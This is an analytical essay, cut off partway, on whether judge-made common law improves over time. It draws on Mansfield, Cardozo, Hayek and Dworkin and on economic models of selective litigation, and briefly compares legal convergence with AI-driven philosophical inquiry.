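# Does the common law converge toward better rules, and would AI-driven philosophical inquiry?

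## What it means to say that judge-made law improves

The common law is law that judges make by deciding cases, as opposed to statutes, which legislatures pass. It began in England, and courts in the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, among others, still use versions of it. Legislatures in these countries have changed a good deal of it by statute, but much of contract law, trust law and tort law (the law of wrongs, such as careless injury, for which the victim can sue) still rests only on earlier court decisions.

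No one designed the common law, but lawyers have claimed since the eighteenth century that it "works itself pure". In the 1970s several economists reached a similar view by a different route, arguing that bad rules tend to disappear. To check such claims, we need to know how a court decision becomes a rule and what would count as a better one.

### From a dispute to a rule

Most disputes do not change the law. In virtually every common law country, the vast majority of tort suits settle before trial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*. Typically the defendant pays something, the plaintiff (the person suing) drops the case, and the rule stays as it was. In most cases that do go to court, the parties agree about the law, and the judge or jury only has to decide whose account of the facts to believe. A decision can become a precedent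 only when the parties disagree about the law itself, and even then the trial court's ruling has little effect on anyone else. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, note that later courts do not treat trial opinions as binding, so only appeals, a tiny minority of all disputes, produce authoritative statements of a rule.

One of the best-known of these statements comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, about a barge that sank in New York harbour. In January 1944 two men from a tug badly adjusted the moorings of a row of six barges, and the row broke loose. One of the barges, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody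 was aboard to notice the leak, because the bargee, the man employed to look after the barge, had left the evening before.

The trial judge found these facts and held the two companies that owned and chartered the tug liable for all the damage to the barge. On appeal, the companies argued that the barge's owner should share the liability. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, reviewed earlier decisions on absent bargees, starting with one from 1843, and found no general rule in them. He then worked out what a general rule would have to depend on, and held that the owner should have had a man aboard during the working hours of daylight unless the man had an excuse for being away. He said expressly that the court held no more than that, and left open what an owner must do at night. The barge's owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking, and the case went back to the trial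 court.

An opinion of this kind normally sets out the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning, a ruling on the question and the outcome for the parties. Only the ruling binds later courts. Lawyers call it the *ratio decidendi*, and they call the judge's passing remarks, which bind nobody, *obiter dicta*. Judges seldom state explicitly which part is the ruling, so its breadth is open to argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking from a bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable, but its ruling could be read as covering drinks, anything people consume, or any carelessly made article that can hurt someone.

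Precedent, or *stare decisis*, means that a court follows the rules laid down in earlier decisions. A higher court's decisions bind the courts below it, and most appeal courts also follow their own. In common law countries, judges do this even when they think the earlier judges got the law wrong, so anyone who expects the law to improve has to explain how courts depart from a bad precedent. They can distinguish the earlier case or overrule it.

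A court distinguishes a precedent by making a further fact relevant to the outcome, which narrows the precedent without overturning it. Suppose a trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, wrongly gives some of it away. A court rules that the recipient, who paid nothing, must return it, even though she didn't know of the wrong. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing, but he has since pledged the property as security for a loan. The later court may rule that a recipient who has relied on the gift to his own disadvantage can keep it. The earlier decision survives, since the woman in that case would still lose, but the rule now applies to fewer people. Even a court that has no power to reject a precedent may distinguish it. The main limits are that the new ruling must keep the conditions of the old one and be consistent with the old result.

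Overruling replaces the precedent with a different rule, for instance that innocent recipients never have to give the property back. Only a court of sufficient rank can do this, and an appeal court generally needs more than a belief that its own earlier decision was wrong to overrule it; it may have to find the decision "clearly" wrong. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2005), in *The Evolution of Precedent*, analyse the two ways of changing a rule separately. They add that judges often use neither, partly because changing a rule takes extra work and invites criticism. A judge who mildly dislikes a precedent may well leave it alone.

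### Better by what measure

Lawyers who say that the law improves have often meant that it becomes more coherent. On this view, a rule is better if it fits the principles that best explain and justify the other decided cases. Coherence is therefore measured within one body of law. For example, some legal systems let parents recover the cost of raising a healthy child born after a negligently performed sterilisation, and others refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both answers may be correct, each within its own doctrine. A body of law can also be perfectly coherent but built on bad principles.

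Another measure is whether the person who loses under the rule is the one who ought to lose, as justice requires. Many philosophers of tort law hold that its whole purpose is to do justice between the wrongdoer and the victim. People disagree about what justice requires, especially in the cases that reach appeal courts. In a leading English case, a farmer who had been warned that his hayrick might catch fire tried to reduce the danger but increased it, and the fire destroyed a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still made him pay. One can argue that this was unfair to the farmer, or that excusing him would have been unfair to the neighbour.

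Economists mostly use efficiency. An efficient rule is the rule that makes the total cost of harm, precautions and disputes as small as possible, whoever bears it. Hand's opinion in the barge case contains the standard way of applying the idea to accidents. He let P stand for the probability that a barge breaks away, L for the injury if it does, and B for the burden of adequate precautions, and made the owner liable if

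B < P × L

Hand put no figures on the *Anna C*, but suppose a watchman costs 60 and cuts the chance of a 1,000 loss from 10% to 2%. The expected loss falls from 100 to 20, a saving of 80. Since that is more than the watchman costs, the owner should hire one, and a court applying the test would find an owner negligent for not doing so.

That calculation uses the reduction in the probability, whereas Hand's own wording uses the probability itself. Gennaioli and Shleifer state the corrected formula, and the difference can decide a case. If the watchman costs 90, that is still less than P × L, which is 100, but he saves only 80, so hiring him wastes money.

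Efficiency does not depend on who bears the loss. With the watchman in place, the total cost is 80, made up of 60 in wages and 20 in expected harm. Under a negligence rule, an owner who hires the watchman owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the victims bear the 20. Under strict liability, the owner pays for accidents however careful he was. He still hires the watchman, because spending 60 on wages cuts his expected liability by 80, but he also bears the remaining 20. Both rules lead to the same precautions and the same expected harm, so they are equally efficient unless one makes lawsuits more expensive, though the victims would prefer strict liability.

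Judging whether a rule is efficient also requires measuring harms that have no market price. Richard Posner, the legal scholar and later judge who did most to spread the economic view, measured benefits and harms by what people would pay to gain or avoid them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* objects that what people would pay depends on what they have. A rule that spares a rich man a small annoyance but deprives a poor man of sleep can count as efficient. The rich man must gain enough to compensate the poor man, but the test does not require him to do so.

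Efficiency may be hard to apply even for someone who accepts it as the standard. Rubin (1998) warns in *Judge Made Law* that whether a particular rule is efficient often depends on transaction costs (the costs of finding, negotiating and enforcing a bargain) that nobody has measured. Still, economists have built nearly all the formal models of legal change around efficiency, and it makes the claim that the law improves specific enough that it could be false.

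### Four meanings of "converge"

People who say that the common law converges toward better rules may be claiming any of the following:

- Settling: a rule stops changing, whether or not it is a good one.
- Agreement between courts: separate jurisdictions arrive at the same rule.
- Average improvement: changes make the law better on average, though some make it worse.
- Reaching the best rule: the courts end up with the rule that no available alternative beats.

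Imagine ten states whose courts at first require no precautions for barges, at an expected cost of 100 per barge. Courts in nine of the states come to require a watchman, which brings the total down to 80. Courts in the tenth come to require guards around the clock, who cost 120 and cut the risk to 1%, for a total of 130. The average across the ten states is now 85. The law has improved on average, although it has become worse in one state and the states' rules now differ.

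Some years later the tenth state adopts the rule too, and no court changes it again. The rule has settled, and the average cost has fallen to 80. But suppose that a second mooring line would cost 15 and cut the risk to 4%, for a total of 55. The watchman passed Hand's test because the courts compared him with doing nothing. Compared with the extra line, he costs 45 more and prevents only 20 more of expected harm. No court requires the line, because no party ever proposed it. The example is invented, but real judges work under a similar limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a court in a tort case usually weighs only a few possible rules, even where a quite different scheme would do more good.

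Evidence for one of these claims may therefore have little bearing on another. If a rule keeps changing while the conditions it governs stay much the same, that counts against the claim that courts are converging on the efficient answer, as Niblett and colleagues reason. Stability or agreement is much weaker evidence that courts have reached that answer. A rule can stop changing because lawyers have given up attacking it, and courts in different states can agree because their judges copy one another. Even perfect efficiency would not guarantee agreement, since two rules can be equally efficient and still decide the same dispute differently, as negligence and strict liability do for the leftover 20.

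### Judges who aim and rules that get filtered

Judges might improve the law because they are trying to. Posner thought they had reasons to favour efficient rules. If he was right, the quality of the law depends on what judges want and what they can find out. Even judges who want good rules may struggle to work out which rules are good. A judge sees one past transaction between two parties, who may be quite unlike the many people who will live under the rule and never sue. Few judges have training in economics or statistics.

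The law might also improve without anyone intending it, if bad rules come before the courts more often than good ones and so get replaced more often. Paul Rubin and George Priest proposed this hypothesis, known as selective litigation, in 1977. It assumes less about judges, but it needs a mechanism to explain why bad rules would attract more lawsuits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explanations that do not rely on judges' aims are incomplete without a mechanism.

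The claim that judge-made law improves needs a mechanism to support it. Rubin remarks that economists who study markets describe a process, competition, and show that it leads to efficient prices, rather than checking the price each firm charges. Scholars of law and economics have mostly examined legal rules one at a time, asking whether each is efficient. Their conclusions apply only to the rules they examined, are only as good as their guesses about costs, and give no reason to trust the next rule the courts produce.

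Such a process can go wrong through path dependence or lock-in. A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events as well as the merits of the options. This would be the case if courts had come to require mooring lines simply because an early case happened to concern a frayed rope. Lock-in occurs when a state persists because it is hard to leave or nobody has reason to challenge it, even though people know of a better one or could find one.

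Philosophy done by AI systems raises the same question in a harder form. A computer can check a formal proof, and an engineer can load a bridge until it fails, but philosophers have no agreed test of a correct answer about, say, what people owe to future generations. If AI systems come to do much of the arguing, people will not be able to check the conclusions against known answers, so any trust in those conclusions will have to come largely from the process that produced them. Courts have long made disciplined judgments without such a test. No outside authority could tell Hand whether he was right about the bargee. He had argument from both sides, a record of the facts, a duty to give reasons, and a century of earlier decisions that he had to deal with. The duty to deal with earlier decisions has the least certain value for philosophy. A philosopher who comes to doubt an old conclusion can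 reopen it, while a court may have to follow a decision that its own judges believe is wrong.

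## The lawyers' claim, from Mansfield in 1744 to Dworkin in 1986

The phrase "works itself pure" comes from an argument about an oath in *Omychund v Barker*, which the Court of Chancery in London heard in 1744. Omychund, a Calcutta merchant, was suing the family of Hugh Barker, a dead official of the East India Company, over dealings in silk and other goods. Barker's son had already sued Omychund in the same dispute, and the Society of Antiquaries of London's *Document relating to a bill of complaint regarding trading in Calcutta* is a copy of Omychund's answer to that suit.

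Omychund's evidence included statements by Hindu witnesses in Calcutta. They had sworn in the way their religion prescribed, by touching a Brahmin priest. Witnesses in English courts normally swore on the Gospels, and Edward Coke, the most influential English judge of the previous century, had written that an infidel could not be a witness. Barker's lawyers asked the court to refuse the evidence.

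William Murray, the government's Solicitor General, argued for Omychund. He later became Lord Mansfield and, from 1756 to 1788, Chief Justice of the King's Bench, one of the main common law courts. No statute dealt with Hindu witnesses, and Murray used this gap to argue for the common law. He said that the occasions for making rules do not all arise at once, and that a statute can seldom provide for every case. The common law "works itself pure by rules drawn from the fountain of justice", and for that reason he ranked it above an act of Parliament. The court admitted the evidence.

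The case shows the mechanism Murray had in mind. The purpose of an oath is to bind the witness's conscience. As long as nearly every witness was a Christian, swearing on the Gospels served that purpose, and nobody had to ask whether the law required the Gospels themselves or only an oath that bound the conscience. A Hindu witness forced the court to decide, because an oath on the Gospels would have meant nothing to him. The judges dropped the rule requiring the Gospels and kept the principle behind it. Someone drafting a statute a century earlier would probably never have thought of the problem.

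Murray explains how judges get opportunities to improve a rule, but the only reason he gives why they would use them well is that the rules come from the fountain of justice. He was also arguing for a client who had no statute to rely on, so he had good reason to rank statutes low.

### Finding the law and making it

Coke had already described the law as refined over time. In 1607 he told James I that the king could not decide lawsuits himself, because deciding them required "artificial reason", which a person acquires only through long study and experience of the law. He later wrote that generations of learned men had so refined English law that no single person could have produced it, even one who had all the reason scattered among many heads. He concluded that nobody ought to be wiser than the law. That leaves little room for improvement, and the judges in *Omychund* ignored it when they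 set aside Coke's view of infidels.

William Blackstone gave the standard account of how judges could correct the law without making it. His *Commentaries* of the 1760s were the first orderly survey of English law that a layman could read. The part called *Of the Laws of England* divides the law into written law, or statutes, and unwritten law, which is mainly general custom. In his view, judges find and declare the unwritten law. In *Introduction to the Laws of England*, he described the whole system as "approved by the experience of ages".

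Blackstone thought a court could reject a precedent that was flatly absurd or unjust, because nothing contrary to reason could be law (Oldham 1991, *From Blackstone to Bentham*). On this view, a judge who did so corrected a mistake about the law without changing the law itself. This gave judges a respectable way to get rid of bad decisions. But if a bad decision was never law, the law cannot contain bad rules, and the claim that it purifies itself becomes true by definition.

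Jeremy Bentham, who had heard Blackstone lecture at Oxford, thought judges plainly made law and made it in the worst possible way. People can learn what a statute requires before they act, but they may learn of a judge-made rule only when a court punishes them under it. Bentham compared this to training a dog by waiting until it misbehaves and then beating it. He didn't think well-meaning judges could solve the problem by gradually improving the rules. Shientag (1941), in *Lord Mansfield Revisited*, quotes his warning to such judges that "partial amendment is bought at the expense of universal certainty". A judge who improves a rule in one case leaves everyone else unsure which rule will change next.

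Bentham wanted Parliament to replace the common law with a complete code based on utility. In one plan, the government would print the code as charts and hang them wherever they applied, with the law of travel in every turnpike house and the law of commerce in every shop. Oldham considers the scheme hopelessly impractical. He also cites Richard Posner's complaint that Bentham worried about every monopoly except the monopoly of political power. Bentham did accept that new cases would turn up and lead the legislator to amend the code, so he agreed with Murray that nobody can foresee everything. They disagreed about who should correct the law and whether a correction has to wait until someone loses a lawsuit.

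Lord Camden, a judge and a rival of Mansfield, shared the worry about certainty. He told Parliament that a judge's business was to say how the law stands, and that if judges decided by moral fitness, each would carry a separate court "in his own breast" and their decisions would vary as much as their tempers. Mansfield saw the danger too, and in 1786 he refused to let local magistrates decide cases under the poor laws by their own sense of fairness, because honest men would reach different results on the same facts, leaving no rule at all.

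### What happened to Mansfield's own rulings

Mansfield spent 32 years as Chief Justice, so his career is a fair place to look for the process he had described. He said in 1774 that the law of England would be "a strange science indeed" if it rested only on precedents, which he thought served to illustrate principles and make them certain. He was very successful in commercial law, where few precedents constrained him. Shientag credits him with virtually creating the English law of insurance, including the duty to disclose the relevant facts to the insurer.

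He did much worse where the older law was settled. English courts enforced an ordinary promise only if the other side gave something in return, which lawyers call consideration. In 1765 Mansfield held that a written promise made in business needed none, but the House of Lords rejected that rule within twenty years. He also held that a moral obligation could count as consideration, and this lasted until an English court rejected it in 1840. In 1881 a senior judge, Sir George Jessel, complained that a creditor could agree to take a horse, a canary or a tomtit in settlement of a debt, but not a smaller sum of money. The House of Lords reluctantly confirmed the rule in 1884.

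New York eventually dropped much of this doctrine, mostly through legislation. Statutes passed on the advice of the state's Law Revision Commission made several kinds of written agreement binding without consideration. Shientag, himself a New York judge, regards this as a vindication of Mansfield. It may well vindicate Mansfield's view of contracts, but it fits poorly with what he said in 1744, since a statute had to remove a rule that the courts had failed to remove.

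His attempt to reform the law of wills had the same outcome. In *Perrin v Blake*, a man had written in his will that none of his children should be able to dispose of his estate for longer than their own lives. He then left land to his son for life and afterwards to the son's heirs. Under a sixteenth-century rule, those words gave the son an interest that he could sell, and he sold it, leaving the heirs with nothing. Mansfield thought the father's plain intention should prevail. A higher court reversed him, with Blackstone, by then a judge, playing a leading part. Legislation later adopted Mansfield's view.

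In another case in 1782, Mansfield had to hold that a tenant who set fire to his rented house had not committed a felony. He thought the rule's reasoning wretched, but nine judges had agreed on the rule, and he said that only the legislature could now remedy it. He even defended such restraint in property cases. If people have bought and sold land in reliance on a mistaken rule, correcting it upsets completed transactions, so judges have more reason to leave the mistake alone the longer it lasts.

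Courts sometimes abandoned a rule on their own. Mansfield held in 1760 that a person must return money that he cannot in justice keep, such as money paid to him by mistake. Later English judges made an exception for mistakes about the law, which they settled on in 1802. The House of Lords abandoned the exception in 1998. If the exception was a bad rule, this can count as the common law purifying itself, though it took almost two hundred years.

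Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, attacked the respect for old rules in "The Path of the Law" (1897). He called it revolting to have no better reason for a rule than that a court laid it down in the time of Henry IV, and worse if the original reasons had vanished and the rule survived through "blind imitation of the past". His objection damages Blackstone's appeal to the experience of ages. If judges copied a rule from one another without asking whether it worked, four hundred years of use are hardly better evidence for it than the first decision was.

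### Cardozo's argument from many judges

Benjamin Cardozo, a judge on New York's highest court and later on the US Supreme Court, knew all this and was still fairly optimistic. In *The Nature of the Judicial Process* (1921) he admitted that judges make law and that their temperaments affect it. His argument that the results are nevertheless good goes roughly like this:

1. Every judge has leanings. One cares most about history and another about social utility, and some fear change while others are impatient for it.
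2. Over many cases these eccentricities balance one another.
3. Later cases test each ruling again. Judges build on the sound ones and gradually discard the bad ones.
4. The law that comes out of this is steadier than the work of the individual judges, and on average worth more.

The balancing works only if the judges' errors are reasonably independent. Suppose that the right award for a certain injury is 100, and that each judge's award is typically off by 20, as often too high as too low. If the errors are independent, the average of 25 awards will typically be off by only 4. In general, if a single judge's typical error is s, the correlation between any two judges' errors is r, and there are n judges, the typical error of the average is

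s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With a correlation of 0.5, the average of the same 25 awards is off by about 14, and adding a thousand more judges hardly helps. If a shared prejudice leads all the judges to undervalue the injury by 20, averaging removes none of that error.

Cardozo's examples are mostly differences in method and temperament. Judges may well have differed enough in those respects, but they were much more alike in class and training. Precedent also makes them less independent, because later judges read earlier opinions before deciding. If 24 judges follow the first one out of deference, all 25 decisions together contain little more information than the first.

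Courts usually follow the latest authoritative ruling rather than an average of past ones, so a judge with the opposite bias can offset an earlier judge's bias only if he is willing to change what that judge did. Gennaioli and Shleifer later formally modeled how biased judges might improve the law in this way.

Discarding bad rulings, unlike balancing biases, doesn't require errors in opposite directions. One later court that sees the mistake can be enough, but the rule has to come before that court again, and the court has to be free to act. It also must not share the belief that caused the mistake, or the bad result will look just. Cardozo took comfort in the law's flaws being visible, since people can correct what they can see, but this gives no reassurance about flaws that a whole generation of lawyers fails to notice.

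Cardozo wanted judges to be more willing to abandon rules that had turned out badly, but he also thought they could not do their work if every past decision could be challenged in every case. Later judges need some deference to precedent to build on good rulings, but that deference also protects bad ones. Even if every step of the argument holds, it supports only the conclusion that the law improves on average. Cardozo himself did not expect court judgments to be perfect reason.

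### Hayek, Leoni and the missing prices

Friedrich Hayek, an economist, and Bruno Leoni, an Italian lawyer, gave a different reason for trusting judge-made law. Hayek had argued in 1945 that most useful knowledge is local and informal. A shopkeeper knows what his customers like, and a foreman knows a particular machine's quirks. They couldn't write all of this down for a central planner, and often don't realise they know it. Other people can still use this knowledge through market prices, because prices respond to what each person does.

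Hayek and Leoni thought something similar was true of law. In their view, the common law grows one dispute at a time out of the customs and expectations people develop in dealing with one another, without anyone designing the whole. A judge therefore works with knowledge that no legislature could assemble. Mansfield's commercial cases fit this picture quite well, since he drew heavily on merchants' customs, although he insisted that a custom also had to be honest and fair. Leoni compared legislation to a planned economy, in which a few directors decide for everyone with far too little information.

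Christainsen (1990), in *Law as a Discovery Procedure*, uses the same comparison to criticize the courts. He accepts Hayek's account of markets but points out that they correct mistakes as well as collect knowledge, because people who are wrong about what others want lose money. If a restaurant serves food that nobody likes, its owner has to change the menu or close. A judge who lays down a wasteful rule loses nothing, and no rival can take over his court and run it better. Christainsen concludes that common law judges are in the position of central planners, because they cannot know all the relevant local facts and they get nothing like a market signal when they have gone wrong.

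Hayek thought the common law sometimes went wrong because judges came from one class and mistook its traditional views for justice, and he wanted legislation to correct the results. Christainsen replies that the main issue is government ownership of the courts, which nobody can buy or sell, rather than the judges' class. Upper-class people could run good hotels, he argues, because guests can go elsewhere.

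His alternative is a system of private courts that compete for business. He admits that some people might fight rather than accept any court's decision, but he offers two historical examples in reply. There was relatively little violence in the California gold fields of the late 1840s, where people established property rights without a government. Medieval Iceland had a private legal system, and one estimate puts its highest rate of killings near the US murder rate in 1976. These examples suggest that private law need not lead to constant bloodshed, but they don't show that the rules got better. A court that depends on fees also has a reason to please whoever chooses the court, who may not be the person a bad rule harms.

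The objection to public courts is still a good one. The analogy with markets is not enough by itself, and anyone who relies on it has to say what takes the place of losses. Appeals and criticism from other lawyers provide some feedback, and so do the parties' lawsuits, if Rubin and Priest were right that bad rules attract more of them. How much these lawsuits help depends on who finds it worthwhile to sue, and economists have reached very different conclusions. Christainsen cites a review in which Peter Aranson counted 5,971,968 possible combinations of assumptions about the legal process, many of which lead to efficient law and many of which do not.

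### Dworkin's purer law

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed the old phrase in the last chapter of *Law's Empire* (1986). He called it a trope that sentimental lawyers cherish, but he thought it held some truth.

Dworkin's theory, law as integrity, is a version of the coherence standard. Under this theory, a judge should decide a hard case by the principles that fit the existing statutes and decisions well enough and show them in the best moral light. One of Dworkin's examples is the English rule that people could sue most professionals for careless work, but not barristers for how they conducted a case in court. Unless some principle justifies treating barristers differently, the law is inconsistent, and integrity counts against the exemption.

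A judge can't always act on such a conclusion, because precedent or an Act of Parliament may bind him, and he has to respect the limits of his office. Dworkin counts these constraints as part of the present law. But we can also set them aside and ask which principles of justice would best justify the legal system as a whole. The answer describes a purer law, which the present law already points to but only partly achieves. Dworkin thought that working it out was a job more for philosophers than for judges.

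This does not predict that courts will get there. Murray, Cardozo and Hayek all described a process that was supposed to improve the law, and their claims fail if it doesn't. Their claims would be weaker if courts replaced good rules as readily as bad ones, or if the worst rules usually survived until a legislature removed them. Mansfield's failures over consideration and wills are evidence against them, though a few rulings by one judge can't settle the matter.

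Dworkin's claim could survive even if the law got worse for a century, because existing law can point to a purer law that courts never reach. The claim would be weaker if the decisions conflicted so badly that no set of principles fit them, or if several incompatible sets fit and justified them equally well, since there would then be no single purer law to point to. Coherent law can still rest on bad principles, so purifying the law of a slave society could make it more consistent and no less cruel.

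In 2000 the House of Lords abolished the barristers' exemption. That decision slightly supports the claim that courts gradually remove bad rules, and a decision to keep the exemption would have slightly weakened it. Dworkin's argument didn't depend on the outcome, because if the judges had kept the exemption, he could have said that they were wrong.

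## 1973 to 1977: Posner, Rubin and Priest on why bad rules are litigated away

In *Economic Analysis of Law* (1973), Richard Posner weighed the costs and benefits of common law doctrines, largely by intuition, and concluded that most of them were efficient. He thought statutes were different. Rubin's *Common Law and Statute Law* (1982) summarises his view that legislatures are more concerned with redistributing wealth, usually toward special interests. Gennaioli and Shleifer split the question Posner raised into whether precedents converge to fixed rules and whether those rules are efficient. Posner hypothesised that the common law at least tends toward efficient rules.

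Posner's explanation starts from the arguments that legislators and judges are allowed to consider. Farmers can ask a legislator for help because they have had a bad year, and they can promise him their votes. A farmer who tells a judge that he is poor and deserving should get nowhere, because the judge has to decide on grounds that would apply to anyone in the same position. Interest groups can't lobby the judge either, and he normally gains nothing personally from the result.

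Posner thought this left a judge with two possible aims, increasing society's total wealth or redistributing it. Courts are badly equipped for redistribution. They can't levy taxes, and they see too few cases to change how much whole groups of people have. If a judge always excuses poor tenants from paying rent, the tenants in his court gain, but landlords will charge the next poor tenants more or refuse to take them. Miceli (2008), in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, quotes a later edition of Posner's book, in which Posner says that judges who can do little about how the pie is sliced "might as well concentrate on increasing its size".

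Posner argues by elimination, but he doesn't rule out enough other motives. A judge whom nobody can bribe, lobby or dismiss is free to pursue efficiency, but he is equally free to follow his political opinions or his sense of fairness, or to do less work. Posner's argument works only if judges care about efficiency.

Rubin says economists never found this very convincing, because they prefer not to explain behaviour by people's tastes. One can explain almost any decision after the fact by supposing the judge had a taste for it. Economists wanted a process like market competition, which would produce efficient rules even if no judge was trying to.

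Later attempts to give judges a measurable motive gave Posner little support. In 1980 Rubin and Richard Higgins tested whether judges try to avoid reversal by higher courts because they want promotion. They found only a weak relation between reversal and promotion, and no sign that older judges, who have less to gain from promotion, behaved differently. Mark Cohen later found that federal judges were more likely to be promoted if they had ruled as the Justice Department wanted in two kinds of case. Ambition may therefore affect some decisions, but that doesn't explain why a judge would choose the efficient rule for a barge accident. Posner himself wrote in 1993 that judges' behaviour was, for economists, "a mystery that is also an embarrassment".

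Posner's contrast between efficient common law and inefficient statutes is also doubtful. Rubin points out that much of the efficient American land law came from nineteenth-century legislatures. New York statutes of 1827–28 simplified the feudal forms of landholding that the common law had preserved, and other statutes allowed married women to buy and sell land. In the twentieth century, judges refused to enforce contract terms that they considered "unconscionable", although Rubin, following the legal scholar Richard Epstein, thinks consumers often had good reasons to accept those terms. He concludes that Posner was really comparing periods, since most older law was efficient and made by judges, while most recent law was inefficient and made by legislatures. Rubin examined only three areas of law, so this is far from proof, but it fits what happened to Mansfield's reforms of contracts and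 wills, where legislatures removed rules that the courts had kept.

### Why some disputes go to trial

In consecutive articles in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1977, Rubin and Priest described selective litigation, which was the kind of process economists wanted. Both began with the parties to a lawsuit, because a judge can decide only the cases people bring. Zywicki (2002), in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, calls this the "demand" side of lawmaking.

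They used a model of lawsuits that William Landes had published in 1971. The plaintiff works out what a trial is worth to him, which is his chance of winning multiplied by what he would gain, minus his legal costs. He will not settle for less than that. The defendant works out what a trial would cost him, including his own legal costs, and will not pay more than that to avoid it. If the defendant's maximum is at least as high as the plaintiff's minimum, they can find a sum that suits both. They go to trial if

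p₁G − p₂L > C

where G is what the plaintiff gains by winning, L is what the defendant loses, p₁ and p₂ are the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, and C is their joint legal costs.

In an ordinary dispute over a debt, the plaintiff gains what the defendant loses. If they also agree about the odds, the plaintiff's expected gain equals the defendant's expected loss, and they settle to save the lawyers' fees. They go to trial only if their stakes are unequal, as in Rubin's model, or if they estimate the odds differently, as in Priest's.

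### Rubin's model: a railway and its neighbours

Suppose sparks from a railway's engines set fire to crops beside the line. The railway can prevent this by fitting guards to its engines for 60 a year, or the farmers can prevent it by keeping a strip of land bare for 100 a year. Either precaution is enough on its own, and each costs less than the fires would. The efficient rule makes the railway bear the loss from fires, because the railway will then fit the guards. But suppose the courts' existing rule leaves the loss on the farmers. They will keep the strip bare, and preventing the fires will cost 40 a year more than it needs to.

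The farmers sue after a fire and ask the court to change the rule. Both sides expect the decision to apply to them for the next ten years. Over that period, ignoring interest, the farmers would gain 1,000 from a new rule and the railway would lose 600. If both sides think there is a 50% chance of a change, the farmers expect to gain 500 from a trial and the railway expects to lose 300.

Whether the two sides settle depends on their legal costs. If a trial costs each side 50, the farmers will accept no less than 450 to drop the case and the railway will pay no more than 350, so they go to trial. If it costs each side 150, the farmers will accept 350 and the railway will pay up to 450, so they settle at, say, 400, and the bad rule stays. A settlement can suit both sides only if it saves them more than 200 in combined legal costs.

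The gap comes entirely from what the two sides stand to gain or lose in the future, so the crops that have already burned don't affect it. If those crops were worth 40, the farmers would expect to gain another 20 from a trial and the railway would expect to lose another 20, leaving the gap at 200.

Under the efficient rule the figures reverse:

| | Farmers bear the loss | Railway bears the loss |
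|---|---|---|
| Cost of precautions per year | 100 | 60 |
| Who wants the rule changed | Farmers | Railway |
| Their gain from a change, over ten years | 1,000 | 600 |
| The other side's loss | 600 | 1,000 |
| Expected gain at even odds | 500 | 300 |
| Expected loss at even odds | 300 | 500 |
| Result | Trial if joint legal costs are below 200 | Settlement |

The railway would now like to change the rule, but the farmers would lose more from the change than the railway would gain. The farmers would give up as much as 500 to avoid a trial, perhaps by dropping claims for past fires, and the railway would accept anything over 300. The two sides can therefore settle even if a trial would involve no legal fees.

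The general condition for a trial in this model is

p × W > C

where p is the chance that the court changes the rule and W is the total waste that a change would prevent, here 40 a year for ten years. Large inefficiencies therefore attract lawsuits and small ones may survive. If guards cost the railway 90 a year instead of 60, the waste over ten years is only 100, and the farmers sue only if the joint legal costs are below 50. This is quite a sensible result, since the parties go to court only when the expected saving is worth more than the lawsuit.

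This works even if the judge doesn't care about efficiency. Suppose he decides each challenge by tossing a coin, and a failed challenge doesn't change the odds of the next one. The bad rule then has a 50% chance of surviving one trial but only about a 3% chance of surviving five. With this pair of rules, once the court adopts the efficient one, the parties settle their disputes, so that rule stays.

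### When the parties can bargain around the rule

All this assumes that the railway and the farmers can't cheaply bargain around a bad rule. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the efficient arrangement whatever the legal rule is. Here the farmers could pay the railway 80 a year to fit guards. They would save 20 a year compared with keeping the strip bare, and the railway would make 20 a year after paying for the guards.

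Such a bargain would also remove the reason to sue. If the court then changed the rule, the farmers would save 80 a year. The railway would lose the same amount, because it would lose its profit of 20 and have to pay 60 for the guards. The stakes would be equal, so the parties would settle. The rule would remain, but it would do no harm because the railway would be fitting the guards anyway.

People who cannot make this bargain may also be unable to fight the lawsuit. Fifty farmers may fail to agree on a joint payment because each hopes the others will pay, and they may fail to share the cost of a lawsuit for the same reason. A single large landowner could sue, but he could also make a deal with the railway.

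The model fits better when firms don't know in advance whom they will collide with. A barge company may deal with a different tug in each accident, and it can't sign contracts beforehand with every tug in the harbour. But it and a company with many tugs both have a lasting interest in the rule about absent bargees. If they meet in court, a private deal between them won't get rid of the future waste, because most of their future accidents will involve other companies.

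### Who has a continuing interest

A party that expects many similar disputes, called a repeat player, cares about the legal rule as well as the outcome of the current case. Rubin distinguished situations in which both parties, only one party, or neither party has this interest in the rule.

If both sides have a stake in future cases, the law will probably move toward efficiency. If neither does, the rule stays as it is, good or bad. Suppose the railway is about to close the line and the farmer is about to sell his land. Only the burned crops are at stake, and because the railway and the farmer agree about the odds in court, they settle. Neither has a reason to spend money seeking a better rule for others.

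If only one party expects to litigate the same issue again, precedents come to favour that party, whether or not the resulting rules are efficient. A railway that faces a series of farmers who are about to retire can keep litigating until it gets the rule it wants.

Efficiency therefore requires each party to be typical of everyone who will be on the same side in later disputes, not just to have some interest in those disputes. If the landowner in court has a few fields beside the line but thousands of other farmers face the same risk, his stake is much smaller than the waste the rule causes, so he may settle a case that the farmers together would want to fight.

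### Priest's model: bad rules make disputes bigger

Most people who have a car accident don't expect another one like it, so Rubin's model predicts that they will settle and leave the law unchanged. In Priest's model they may still go to court, because the two sides can disagree about who will win.

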